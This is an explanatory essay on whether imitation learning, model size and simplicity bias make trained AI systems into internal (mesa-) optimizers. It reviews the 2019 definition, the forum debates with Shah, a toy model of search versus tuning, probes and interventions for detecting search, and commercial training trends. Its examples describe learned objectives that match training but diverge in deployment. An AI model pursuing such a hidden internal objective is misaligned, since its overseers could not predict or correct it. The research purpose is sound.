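# How imitation, scale and simplicity bias in training affect whether AI systems become internal optimizers

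## What an internal optimizer is and how one would be recognised

An internal optimizer is a trained AI system that itself searches among possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on some objective. Programmers write this kind of search into an ordinary chess program, but AI safety researchers worry that training a neural network to do a task well could produce a search that nobody wrote. The network would then choose its actions by an objective that no programmer specified, and in new circumstances that objective could favour different actions from those the training objective favours.

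Several writers have argued, mostly in separate places, that three ordinary features of AI development make AI systems more likely to become internal optimizers: developers train models to imitate people, they keep making models larger, and training seems to favour simple solutions. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what counts as an internal optimizer and on whether anyone could tell if a network contained one.

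### How training shapes a network

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, called parameters. A forward pass is one run of the calculation from input to output, and the intermediate values make up the network's internal activity. Training changes the parameters until the outputs score well on a training objective.

The usual training procedure is gradient descent. For each parameter, it works out whether a slight increase or decrease would reduce the network's error on some examples, then moves all the parameters a little in the better direction, and repeats. Trying every combination of parameter values would be hopeless. CompCogNeuro, an online text on computational neuroscience, calculates that even with only a hundred yes-or-no settings, 100 billion neurons working in parallel would each have to try about 10<sup>19</sup> combinations.

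In imitation learning, the training objective rewards a system for matching recorded behaviour. A language model learns this way in its first stage of training, when it predicts the next word of human text and the right answer is the word the writer used.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts instead of copying recorded behaviour. A reward scores the results, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. People learn to balance on a bicycle in roughly this way, because nobody can tell them exactly which muscles to move and they have to learn from falling.

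Many rules fit any finite set of examples. Simplicity bias is the tendency of a training process to settle on one with a short description, meaning one that takes few bits to write down. Similarly, most people shown 2, 4, 6, 8 will continue with 10, although infinitely many more complicated rules fit those numbers equally well.

Model capacity is the range of algorithms that a network can represent. It grows with the network's size and depends on its architecture, the way its parts connect. Capacity limits what training can produce, but even a large network may learn only heuristics, which are rules that map situations to outputs without comparing alternatives.

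### The definition of 2019

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard definition of an optimizer. A system is an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" of possibilities, such as outputs, policies or plans, for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through settings of the parameters. When it produces a network that is also an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and the network the mesa-optimizer, from a Greek prefix they take to mean "below". "Internal optimizer" is a plainer name for a mesa-optimizer.

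Hubinger and colleagues use a bottle cap as an example of something that fails the definition. It keeps water in the bottle very well, but it runs no algorithm. A human designer did the searching earlier, looking through possible tools for one that would hold water. The example comes from *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* by Filan, who gives fellow researcher Abram Demski at least half the credit for it. Hubinger and colleagues also count most image classifiers as non-optimizers. Training optimized these classifiers to make few errors, but they do not in general optimize anything themselves. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm inside it, so one system can be an optimizer while another that behaves identically is not.

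The distinction matters because an internal optimizer chooses by its own criterion, called its internal objective, and nothing in training guarantees that this equals the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Throughout training, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. If the agent is then placed among blue doors and red furniture, and it searches for ways to reach red things, it will navigate competently to the furniture.

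A mesa-optimizer is a whole neural network that implements a search algorithm. Hubinger and colleagues warn against the common misreading that it is a smaller agent that develops inside the network.

Hubinger argues that an internal optimizer should be defined by its internal structure, even though behaviour is easier to observe, because a network's behaviour in training doesn't determine how it will generalise. He was responding to Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, who had argued that behaviour should be easier to predict because gradient descent selects mostly on it. A network that searches and one that uses a large stock of heuristics can produce the same results on every training example and then generalise quite differently. Which one training produces depends on its bias towards some internal structures over others, including simplicity bias, and we can't work out which structures that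 bias favours without first specifying what they are.

Definitions based on outward effects also have problems. One counts a system as optimizing for a goal if the goal is achieved more fully than it would be with the system absent or scrambled. The bottle cap meets this definition, though it isn't an optimizer. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan argues that the definition also excludes some real optimizers, using cases adapted from the philosophy of moral responsibility. If a backup system would have achieved the goal anyway, a real optimizer makes no difference to the outcome and so fails the test.

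Behavioural descriptions are still useful for predicting what an AI will do. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses "motivations" this way in its behavioral selection model, as a summary of what an AI does on which inputs, and says it takes no view on the mechanism. But the arguments about size and simplicity are about mechanism, so behavioural descriptions cannot settle them.

### Where the definition is in dispute

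The first difficulty in recognising an internal optimizer is deciding what counts as "search". NicholasKees and janus (2022) observe in *Searching for Search* that the clear examples, such as the tree search in a chess engine, generate candidate solutions, evaluate them and use the results to narrow the options. People seldom search like that. A strong chess player sees a group of pawns as one unit and ignores most of the legal moves, and someone planning a long journey starts from constraints that any plan must meet, such as getting to the airport. NicholasKees and janus suggest measuring optimization in bits, where picking one solution from 2<sup>N</sup> candidates takes N bits, and then asking where the bits came from. If a player faces about a million possible continuations (2<sup>20</sup>), cuts them to four by intuition and carefully compares those four, eighteen of the bits came from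 intuition and two from comparison. Whether that player "searches" is a matter of degree, and a network could likewise get any share of its optimization from comparing candidates.

The forum post *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* objects that a definition requiring explicit search may be too narrow. Humans are the standard example of an internal optimizer, with evolution as the training process, yet most human actions involve weighing at most three or four options, and nobody has found an explicit objective function in the brain. The post also describes a network trained on a game of chests and keys, in which heading for the nearest key usually earns reward. The network can follow walls until a key comes into view and then move towards it. This heuristic requires no search, but it could still produce the failure people fear, in which the network keeps pursuing keys in a setting where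 they have become useless or harmful.

In the comments on the post, a researcher who co-wrote the 2019 paper largely concedes the point. He is happy to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimizers, but maintains that an agent's goals, however they are best described, need not match the criterion that selected the agent. Another commenter sorts the possible worries by how specific they are, from a system that generalises badly in some arbitrary way to one that contains an explicit search, world model and utility function. He would like people to worry about the level in between, where the system behaves as though it had a goal, but the wrong one.

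A network might optimize only some of the time. In a forum post, the research group EleutherAI describes a network that "contains the machinery" for optimization, which is a weaker condition than being an optimizer. A comment under the post uses three imaginary prisoners to explain why the weaker condition may be the one that matters. Alice thinks only of escape. Carol reads and socialises, and would leave only through an open door. Bob lives like Carol for twenty-three hours a day and plans his escape for one. His psychology resembles Carol's, but from the prison architect's point of view he is nearly as dangerous as Alice. Similarly, a network that runs heuristics on most inputs and searches on a few would mostly resemble a network that never searches, but would be nearly as dangerous as one that always does.

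*Selection vs Control* (Demski 2019) distinguishes two kinds of optimization, and later writers have used this distinction most. Selection works by trying options. The process can produce any candidate, gets feedback on how good it is and tries again, and only the final choice counts. Control follows a single path with no second attempt. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, which turns sensor readings into fin movements without trying out alternative flights. The later post *Control vs Selection* gives a counterpart for selection, a device that could teleport its owner to any point in space and back until it found the target. The 2019 definition covers selection but not control, which Demski thinks is not obviously right. A plant, for example, achieves complicated ends in complicated surroundings without containing an explicit target. One kind can also contain the other. A chess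 program controls the course of a game, where every move is final, by running a selection process before each move.

Demski does not claim that his distinction is the only correct one, and he ends his essay still somewhat confused about it. But there is a good reason to keep the narrow definition when asking what imitation, size and simplicity do. The usual argument from simplicity is that a short search procedure can replace a long list of good moves, and this does not carry over to controllers, which do not search. If we counted every competent controller as an internal optimizer, we would find internal optimizers everywhere and learn nothing about the argument. The drawback of the narrow definition is that a network can fail to meet it and still be dangerous.

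### Four tests

Since search comes in degrees, it helps to break the definition into parts that an experimenter can check one at a time.

- Does the system represent future outcomes, such as the position that a move would lead to?
- Does it compare alternatives, so that more than one candidate is present before it settles on an output?
- Does it use an objective to choose, so that a different objective would lead to a different choice?
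- Does it do better with more computation at the moment of use?

The match with the 2019 definition is loose in places. An optimizer under that definition need not represent the future. Gradient descent, for example, compares parameter settings without predicting later events. Improvement with more computation is also not part of the definition. It is a symptom of most searches, because extra time lets them examine more candidates or look further ahead. Some of the examples above fare roughly as follows.

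| System | Future outcomes | Compares alternatives | Objective chooses | Gains from computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | no | no | no | no |
| Thermostat | no | no | no, a set temperature triggers a correction | no |
| Missile steering by formula | partly, a simple model tracks the target | no | partly, the target enters the formula but nothing is selected | little |
| Key-seeking network | no | barely, it takes the highest of its final scores | no | no |
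| Chess program with tree search | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Good performance alone establishes none of the four. A book of chess openings can give the same move as a program that searched for it, even though the book contains no future positions, rival moves or objective. The key-seeking network looks as though it wanted keys and planned how to get them. The test of computation also needs more than a high score, because a score at one level of computation cannot show how much more computation would help. The experimenter has to vary the computation, by giving a network additional steps before it must act or by letting a language model write out more reasoning before it answers. This is hard with transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Information in a transformer moves only upwards from layer to layer, as NicholasKees and janus point out, so a single forward pass has a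 hard cap on its sequential steps. A gain from extra computation is still only suggestive, because a system that averages noisy readings also improves with time without comparing any plans.

### Probes and causal interventions

The other three tests call for a look inside the network, and researchers have two main instruments for it.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some piece of information from a network's internal activity. If a probe can recover, from a chess network's activity before it moves, where a piece will stand two moves later, then the network contains information about that future square. This doesn't show that the network uses the information. NicholasKees and janus give the example of probes that appear to find "king safety" inside AlphaZero, a chess-playing network. King safety correlates strongly with other things, such as the number of pieces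 left on the board, and the probe may be detecting one of those instead.

A causal intervention tests whether the network uses a representation. The experimenter changes the internal activity and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. If erasing the supposed representation of a future square makes the network play a different move, and erasing unrelated activity of the same size does not, the representation probably helps to cause the move. *J-Space*, an article on a 2026 method for reading language models, asks for both a way to identify a claimed internal representation and evidence of its causal role before anyone accepts it.

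The tests for comparison and for an objective need more specific interventions. Testing for comparison would mean finding two candidate plans inside the network, making one look worse, and checking whether the network switches to the other. To test whether an objective determines the choice, one would alter the objective, leave everything else alone, and check whether the network pursues the new target as skilfully as before. NicholasKees and janus expect a general-purpose search to allow this, because a search that breaks problems into subproblems has to accept many different targets as inputs. A heuristic's target can't be changed separately because it is spread through the rule itself.

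Interventions can mislead as well. The representations in a network depend on one another, so it is hard to change one without affecting others. NicholasKees and janus wonder whether anyone could make a network treat 2 + 2 = 5 as true without breaking the rest of its arithmetic. A failure to find anything is even weaker evidence. If an experimenter uses a simple probe to look for candidate moves and finds none, this shows only that the network has none in a format the probe can read. The experiment would also miss a network that searched over threats or constraints instead of moves. Hudson (2024), in *Searching for Searching for Search*, thinks the whole effort to find search inside networks has such serious conceptual problems that it may not be worth pursuing.

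That seems too pessimistic for small, well-understood tasks. In a maze or a board game, the experimenter knows what a future state is, can list the alternatives, and can say in advance what a plan would have to contain. NicholasKees and janus also suggest training transformers on mazes or chess games, but their reason is that doing well on such data plausibly requires search, so experimenters can concentrate on the mechanisms behind it. In ordinary language, the experimenter has to guess even the list of alternatives.

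## The 2019 argument from varied tasks and larger models

Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that training is more likely to produce an internal optimizer when the tasks are varied and the model can represent a search algorithm. Their argument was theoretical, and they offered no trained network as an example. They expected internal optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. They also doubted that anyone could check whether a given network was an optimizer, because researchers had only limited means of looking inside networks and no precise general definition of an optimizer.

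Some tasks don't require search. A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network that has learned them gains nothing by comparing moves. In chess, however, players keep reaching positions that have never come up before.

### Optimizing during training or during use

Hubinger and colleagues also measure optimization in bits, each of which halves the set of candidates. They argue that reaching a given standard of performance takes some minimum number of bits. Training can do this optimization in advance, by selecting a finely tuned network, or the network can do it during use, by selecting a good action.

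It isn't obvious how to count halvings for gradient descent. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of the argument by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, suggests looking at the share of all possible parameter settings that perform at least as well as the trained network. If one setting in 1,024 does, training has supplied ten bits, since 1,024 is 2<sup>10</sup>. The commenter admits that this is loose, because parameters vary continuously and the settings can't simply be counted, but it is good enough for following the argument.

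Training has to tune a network's behaviour for every situation the network will meet. A network that searches for actions itself only has to find a good one for its current situation, and it can respond to a new situation at once. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution. Natural selection tuned the behaviour of plants directly, and that behaviour stayed simple because selection had to spread its tuning over many circumstances. Animals with nervous systems can work out for themselves what to do, and humans can do so even in surroundings evolution never prepared them for.

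### The toy model

Suppose that an environment contains N situations and that each needs a completely different policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. Training has P bits of optimization to spend, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Building a search that contributes x bits in each situation costs f(x) of them. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into direct tuning, which the N situations have to share. They don't have to share the search, because the network can apply all of it to whichever situation comes up. Each situation therefore receives a total of

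(P − f(x))/N + x

bits, and Hubinger and colleagues assume that training arrives at the x that makes this total largest. The cost f(x) cannot exceed P, and the network's computing power puts a further ceiling on x.

Finding the best x means checking whether one more bit of search is worth building. That bit would add one bit in every situation. Building it would use f′(x) bits of training, where f′ is the rate at which the training needed rises with x. Using those bits for tuning instead would add f′(x)/N bits to each situation. More search is therefore worth building as long as f′(x) is below N.

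Hubinger and colleagues leave f unspecified. Suppose that P is 10,000 and f(x) = x², so that each extra bit of search uses more of the budget than the one before. Then f′(x) = 2x, and the best x is N/2 until x reaches 100, where f(x) uses all of P.

With 10 situations, the best x is 5. Search then uses 25 bits, and the other 9,975 give each situation 997.5 bits of tuning, so search supplies about half a per cent of the total for each situation. With 100 situations, the best x is 50. Search uses 2,500 bits, which leaves 75 bits of tuning per situation, and supplies 40 per cent of the total. With 200 situations, the best x is 100, which uses all 10,000 bits, and it stays at 100 for any larger number of situations.

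Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes many questionable assumptions. For example, the number N is vague, because two mazes might count as two situations or as one, depending on whether we look at the individual turns or at the general problem of finding a way out.

One reader objected that different tasks seldom need completely distinct policies. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, did well on many tasks with the single policy of predicting text. If the mathematical model is changed so that a tenth of the value of every bit of tuning carries over to all situations, then a bit of tuning is worth at least a tenth of a bit everywhere, however large N is. With f(x) = x², the best x then never rises above 5, so even an endlessly varied world would justify no more search than ten unrelated situations.

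### Whether variety also makes search harder to build

The model also assumes that f does not depend on N. Hubinger and colleagues defend this in a footnote, arguing that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same in any environment. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that this sounded "blatantly false" unless only things like AIXI counted as optimizers, which would exclude humans. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about the world and could never be run.

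Shah argued that practical searches depend on knowledge of the problem. Finding the longest route through a network of roads is very hard in general, but it becomes easy if all the roads are one-way and no route leads back to its starting point. A search that exploits this is fast only because somebody built that fact into it. Similarly, a neural network's search would have to contain what the network had already learned about the environment in training, or it would waste effort rediscovering it. There is more to learn about a more varied environment.

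The toy model shows how much this could weaken the argument. Suppose the amount of training that search requires rises in proportion to the number of situations, with f(x) = N·x²/100. This matches the earlier function when N is 100. The total for each situation becomes P/N − x²/100 + x. N no longer appears in any term that contains x, so the best x is 50 for every N up to 400. At 400, search takes all the available training, so the best x falls as N rises further.

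| Situations (N) | Total bits with no search | Best x if f(x) = x² | Total bits | Best x if f(x) = N·x²/100 | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 50 | 1,025 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 125 | 50 | 125 |
| 200 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 75 |
| 400 | 25 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 100 | about 32 | about 32 |

Part of the original argument still holds if Shah is right. Variety still makes a network depend more on whatever search it has, but it doesn't make training favour a stronger search. Even when search takes more optimization to build, it supplies 5 per cent of the total at N = 10, 40 per cent at N = 100 and all of it at N = 400, because tuning is spread over more tasks.

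Hubinger conceded that the difficulty of building a search that supplies a given amount of optimization "definitely will vary with the environment", but said the question was how much. He suspected that this difficulty varies much less between environments than the amount of optimization they need. Shah answered that he had the opposite intuition quite strongly, and the discussion ended there. The footnote now describes the difficulty as "relatively independent" of the environment.

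In terms of the model, they disagree about how fast f grows with N. If f grows more slowly than N, the best x still rises as tasks become more varied, until the budget runs out. The game-playing system AlphaZero supports each view in part. It used the same search procedure for Go, chess and shogi, so the search carried over between games, as Hubinger would expect. But it had to learn its heuristics for judging positions separately for each game.

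### What a larger model adds

The formula does not include the size of the network. Hubinger and colleagues argue separately that size matters because larger models have more capacity, meaning they can represent more algorithms. A network can become an internal optimizer only if some setting of its parameters implements a search. The more algorithms it can represent, the more likely they are to include a search, and the more likely training is to find one if searching would improve the network's score.

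"Capacity" is a slightly misleading word for this property, which Hubinger and colleagues originally called "algorithmic range" but renamed to avoid confusing machine learning researchers. Shah pointed out that a model that stores a separate answer for every input has high capacity in the usual sense, since a big enough table can fit any data, but the only algorithm it can run is lookup. Hubinger and colleagues agree that such a model can never be an internal optimizer. It therefore matters what makes a model larger, because extra layers give a network more steps of computation, while extra rows in a table only add stored answers.

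Hubinger and colleagues also describe an effect that makes search less likely in larger models. A model's size limits how complicated a function it can represent. Training pushes for better performance within that limit, so it favours compressed policies, and they regard a search procedure as a compressed form of all the good moves it would find. (Vendrov disputes this in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, arguing that gradient descent is much less likely to select search than people commonly believe.) A larger network has room for more separate heuristics, so it is under less pressure to compress.

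Making a network larger therefore makes search easier to represent but also less necessary. Hubinger and colleagues don't say which effect is stronger. Shah suspected that the second was. He wrote that if a network did turn out to be doing something like a tree search, a larger network trained in the same way would not be. The answer may depend on the network's initial size. If it is too small to represent any search, growth can only make search more likely. Once it has enough room, further growth may mainly let it memorise more.

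A model with room for a search algorithm will learn one only if training can reach it. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it needs a path to the algorithm along which performance improves at nearly every step. Hubinger and colleagues call this reachability. They worry that a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it brings any benefit. For example, a network that has learned to generate candidate moves but not to evaluate them plays no better than before. In the toy model, training picks the best x directly, so this problem doesn't arise. Whether real training can cross such gaps depends on how easily it escapes from solutions that are better than all nearby ones.

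Memory also affects how much a network can search. A network that must answer after a fixed number of steps has to fit its whole search into them, which implicitly penalizes slow computations. A network that can store intermediate results and return to them can continue a search over several time steps. Recurrent networks can do this in a simple way, because they pass part of their internal activity from one time step to the next. Hubinger and colleagues also imagined networks that keep information from one attempt at a task to the next, but in 2019 these were hypothetical.

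Two of the paper's suggestions for avoiding internal optimizers follow from this analysis. Developers could build many specialised services, each with a narrow set of tasks, instead of one general system. They could also program a search algorithm into the system by hand, so that the network gains less by learning its own. The paper's remaining argument about tasks, which doesn't depend on the number of situations, is that a model that learns to predict people may have to learn something like human planning.

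### Could heuristics be enough?

The argument assumes that search eventually beats heuristics on hard tasks. The main example in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* is chess. In 2019 the best programs for chess, Go and shogi combined learned heuristics with a tree search that programmers had written. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally to play chess well.

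Shah disagreed. He was fairly sure that AlphaZero would play very well even with its search switched off after training, and he would have bet that a larger version would play better still. AlphaZero's programmers also gave it the exact rules of the game, an advantage few systems have. Search generalises well only if the system can tell which options it has, what each would lead to and how good the results would be, and Shah thought it very unclear whether a learned search could do all of this. The systems that learned the video games Dota and StarCraft did not use AlphaZero's approach, and their skill seemed to come mostly from training. He acknowledged that those networks might contain searches that nobody could see.

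Hubinger believed that AlphaZero without its search played at about the level of an International Master, which is strong but not superhuman. He suspected that the network was already doing some search internally and would have to do more to match the full system. In his view, heuristics alone can do fairly well in a varied environment, but some search does better, and more search does better still. Shah thought heuristics alone could reach any level of performance, given a large enough model and enough training, although a hand-written search might still improve the result.

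Another reader offered a game as a counterexample. It starts with an empty string of text. On each turn a player adds "A" or "B", and then SHA-256, a standard scrambling function, replaces the whole string with a new one. After ten turns, the first player wins if the first binary digit of the result is 1. The function is designed to produce output with no usable pattern, so players have no rule of thumb for judging whether a position is promising. But the game can go only 1,024 ways, and a computer can check them all almost instantly.

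This version is small enough to memorise. At most 1,023 positions require a move, and a table could hold the right choice for each. The reader also proposed a one-player version that starts from a random string, for which a table would not work. A little search helps a lot in that version. Someone who plays at random wins about half the time. Trying both letters on the last turn raises this to three quarters, and trying all four combinations on the last two turns raises it to fifteen sixteenths.

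Shah replied that he had meant his claim to apply to "realistic" tasks, which he did not yet know how to define. He later said he was no longer sure whether a network could learn the random version, though he wouldn't have been surprised if it got some accuracy. The game requires search, so it is a counterexample to the claim that heuristics can replace search on every task. But training on the game would almost certainly not produce search, because the network would first have to learn to compute SHA-256 exactly, and comparing endings would not help until it could.

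The discussion then moved to learning itself, a realistic task that one participant thought would be hard to do without search. Shah answered that people learn reasonably well without searching, depending on how loosely one uses the word "search". The other participant described watching a child play logic puzzles. The child first tried moves at random and went back when they failed. Her intuition then improved until she sometimes saw a solution immediately, but she returned to trial and error when the puzzles became harder. Shah accepted that simulating actions and their consequences is search, and that people can do this when they know the rules of a game. But he said that people usually don't have such a good model of their situation and need something else.

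If the child is typical, search and heuristics complement each other. She searched when her heuristics failed, and the search helped her form better ones. This fits the argument from varied tasks well, since unfamiliar puzzles made her search. It also suggests that as training continues, a network might need less search for the same tasks.

Shah expected trained systems to have broad capabilities that they could apply in new areas, but he doubted that they would divide neatly into a search procedure and an objective, since humans don't seem to. This may explain why two of his statements appear inconsistent. He wrote in a forum comment that general AI built with deep learning implies mesa-optimization, but he has also written that most powerful AI systems are very unlikely to be optimizers as the 2019 paper defines them. The statements are compatible if the first uses "mesa-optimization" loosely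 to include systems that pursue goals without an explicit search.

### Separating the disagreements

In 2021 a group of researchers tried to map the whole debate about catastrophic risk from AI in modelling software, and they based the part on internal optimizers mostly on the 2019 paper. The map is a diagram of linked claims, so that someone who rejects the conclusion can point to the claim they disagree with. According to the diagram, an internal optimizer causes a disaster only if advanced AI contains one, its objective matches the training objective in training but not elsewhere, the mismatch is serious enough to be unsafe, and nobody stops the system from being deployed.

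The researchers divided the claim that advanced AI will contain an internal optimizer into smaller ones. First, the AI has to come from a training process, unlike a computer copy of a human brain. Second, search has to be more efficient than a collection of finely tuned algorithms. This could be false if training needs so few examples that it can tune a separate algorithm for every field. Third, the training task has to be general. Predicting the next word in a large collection of text is general because the text covers so many subjects, while learning to write good summaries of news articles is not. Fourth, the training process has to be able to represent a search algorithm and arrive at it.

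These claims depend on one another. A general training task favours internal optimizers only if they generalise better than the alternatives, so anyone who agrees with Shah about heuristics should give little weight to how general the task is. The diagram includes model size only as part of the range of algorithms a model can represent, and it leaves out the opposing effect of limited size, which forces compression.

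A separate part of the diagram uses analogies to estimate how likely an optimizing process is to produce another optimizer. It starts from a prior probability and adjusts it based on firms in an economy, humans under natural selection, and present-day machine learning. AlphaZero is disputed evidence here, because the researchers did not know how much its tree search helped compared with simply having a larger network.

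## Whether commercial agent training favours imitation, size and simplicity

The 2019 argument does not settle whether developers have any reason to train AI systems in the way it describes. The economic premise is that they do, because a company that wants to sell an agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps) does best by starting from recorded human behaviour, making the model large and favouring simple solutions. The claim about imitation is well supported, at least for the early stages of training, but the claims about size and simplicity are less so.

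### Why training starts with imitation

Human text is cheap to obtain because people wrote most of it for other reasons. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a base model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from ordinary web pages and e-books. Nobody has to grade the model's predictions either, since the text already contains the answers.

Reinforcement learning is much harder to start from nothing, because it can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes earns a reward. If a task takes 50 steps and one wrong step ruins it, a fairly competent model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will succeed in about 0.5 per cent of attempts (0.9<sup>50</sup>). A model that picked at random between two options at each step would succeed about once in 10<sup>15</sup> attempts.

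Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, and found that developers pay attention to how often a model succeeds at its training tasks. The usual reinforcement learning algorithms compare several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task it always fails. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A model that is 90 per cent reliable per step completes a 50-step task about 0.5 per cent of the time, so a batch of 64 attempts has only a 28 per cent chance of containing a success. If imitation raises its reliability to 93 per cent per step, its success rate rises to 2.7 per cent, which is enough for reinforcement learning to work.

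The calculation overstates the difficulty, because agents can notice and fix their mistakes, and developers can give partial credit or start with easier tasks. Still, published training recipes put imitation before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek credits pre-training, the text-prediction stage, with giving R1's base model the ability to produce plausible solutions. Reinforcement learning then picks out the good ones. *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a research agent that learns a general pattern of behaviour from examples before reinforcement learning improves on it.

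Imitation also provides more information for the same amount of computation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model can learn up to 16 bits from each token of text early in pre-training and about 3 bits later. It can learn at most one bit from a task graded pass or fail, and an agent may write a million tokens before it is graded. The average reaches one bit only if the model succeeds half the time, and it falls to about 0.05 bits at a success rate of 0.5 per cent. These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, as the article acknowledges, and one bit about whether a plan worked may be more useful than many bits about the wording of a forum comment.

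### How far spending has moved to reinforcement learning

Until about September 2024, developers used around 100 times as much computing power for pre-training most language models as for all later training (post-training), according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Some companies have since begun using more for post-training than for pre-training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that post-training the company's coding agent took more computing power than pre-training its base model. Scale AI, which supplies training data to DeepMind, Meta and Apple, was working mostly on reinforcement learning by February 2026, according to Kantrowitz's *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (2026).

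Companies also pay for purpose-built environments, such as a working copy of a shopping website or a spreadsheet program, in which a model attempts tasks and an automatic grader scores it. Most of the prices Barber and Denain heard were between $200 and $2,000 per task, and they cite an estimate of about $20,000 for a copy of a website. They also cite a news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, puts Anthropic's spending with the main coding and computer-use suppliers at only tens of millions of dollars a year, though growing fast. Both figures are small compared with computing costs, which could reach about $19 billion in 2026 for OpenAI's research and development.

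DeepSeek's experience suggests that these environments matter more than one would expect from their price. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that DeepSeek trained with its existing algorithms after pre-training, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning. The company attributes essentially all of the gains at this stage to larger, more varied and more easily checked sets of tasks and environments.

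Human examples still matter, and good ones are now expensive. Recruiters offer lawyers $400 an hour to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor, which organises such work, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than a year earlier. About 91 per cent of this came from developers of foundation models, according to a report by The Information that 茄子 (2026) relayed in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. The researcher Beren Millidge, quoted in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calls the whole effort a return to the expert systems of earlier decades, except that experts now supply examples for models to imitate instead of rules for programmers to encode. But some of this money pays for grading, which supports reinforcement learning, and Mercor has also bought a maker of training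 environments, as Riley (2026) reported in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*.

Models also increasingly learn from machine-made examples. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees described reusing successful attempts from reinforcement learning as examples for other models to copy. One founder said that companies behind the leaders tend to prefer this because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to run. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter research agent that learned entirely from a fixed dataset, including 33,000 example runs, and matched or beat agents trained with live reinforcement learning.

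The argument from imitation is that a model trained to imitate people is likely to plan because people plan. Examples from another model support that expectation only to the extent that the other model plans.

### Whether companies want larger models

Companies have a commercial reason to build larger models, which have improved fairly predictably when given more training. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* estimates the trend from Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and finds that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was on or above it. Better pre-training also seems to help later training. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, reports that a base model with lower prediction error did better in reinforcement learning.

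But GPT-4.5 also showed the limits of this case, and OpenAI soon retired the model. It cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which were 15 and 10 times the price of GPT-4o, according to *GPT 4.5*. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, suggests in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

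Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably broken this pattern of growth by using less computing power in its final training run than GPT-4.5. New reinforcement learning methods had made it possible to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could now cut pre-training to $20 million without spending more on later training. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors, and smaller models are quicker to experiment on. The research firm SemiAnalysis goes further, claiming that OpenAI used the same base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series.

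Computing power is only a rough guide to size, because it grows with the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. Epoch AI also expected the trend to reverse. Developers could expand later training without raising the total much while it was a small part of that total, but not once it becomes a large part. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* fits that forecast, since it announces a much larger model that will use ten times as much total computing power.

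Companies can also get a cheaper product through distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. DeepSeek used more than 40 teacher models in the last stage of training V4.1-Flash. V4.1-Flash generated its own text, and training moved its probabilities for each next token towards a teacher's. DeepSeek sells the result as a fast, affordable assistant.

### Sparse models

The phrase "larger model" has also become ambiguous. In a sparse expert model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Each layer of V4.1-Flash has 384 experts, six of which run for each token, and one additional expert that always runs. Doubling the number of experts would nearly double the size of the main network, but each token would still pass through only seven in each layer.

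*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* compares three of the company's base models, before any reinforcement learning.

| Base model | Parameters in the main network | Parameters active per token | Factual recall (SimpleQA-Verified) | Coding (BigCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 30.1 | 56.8 |
| V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion when writing, 8 billion when reading | 42.3 | 60.6 |
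| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 55.2 | 59.2 |

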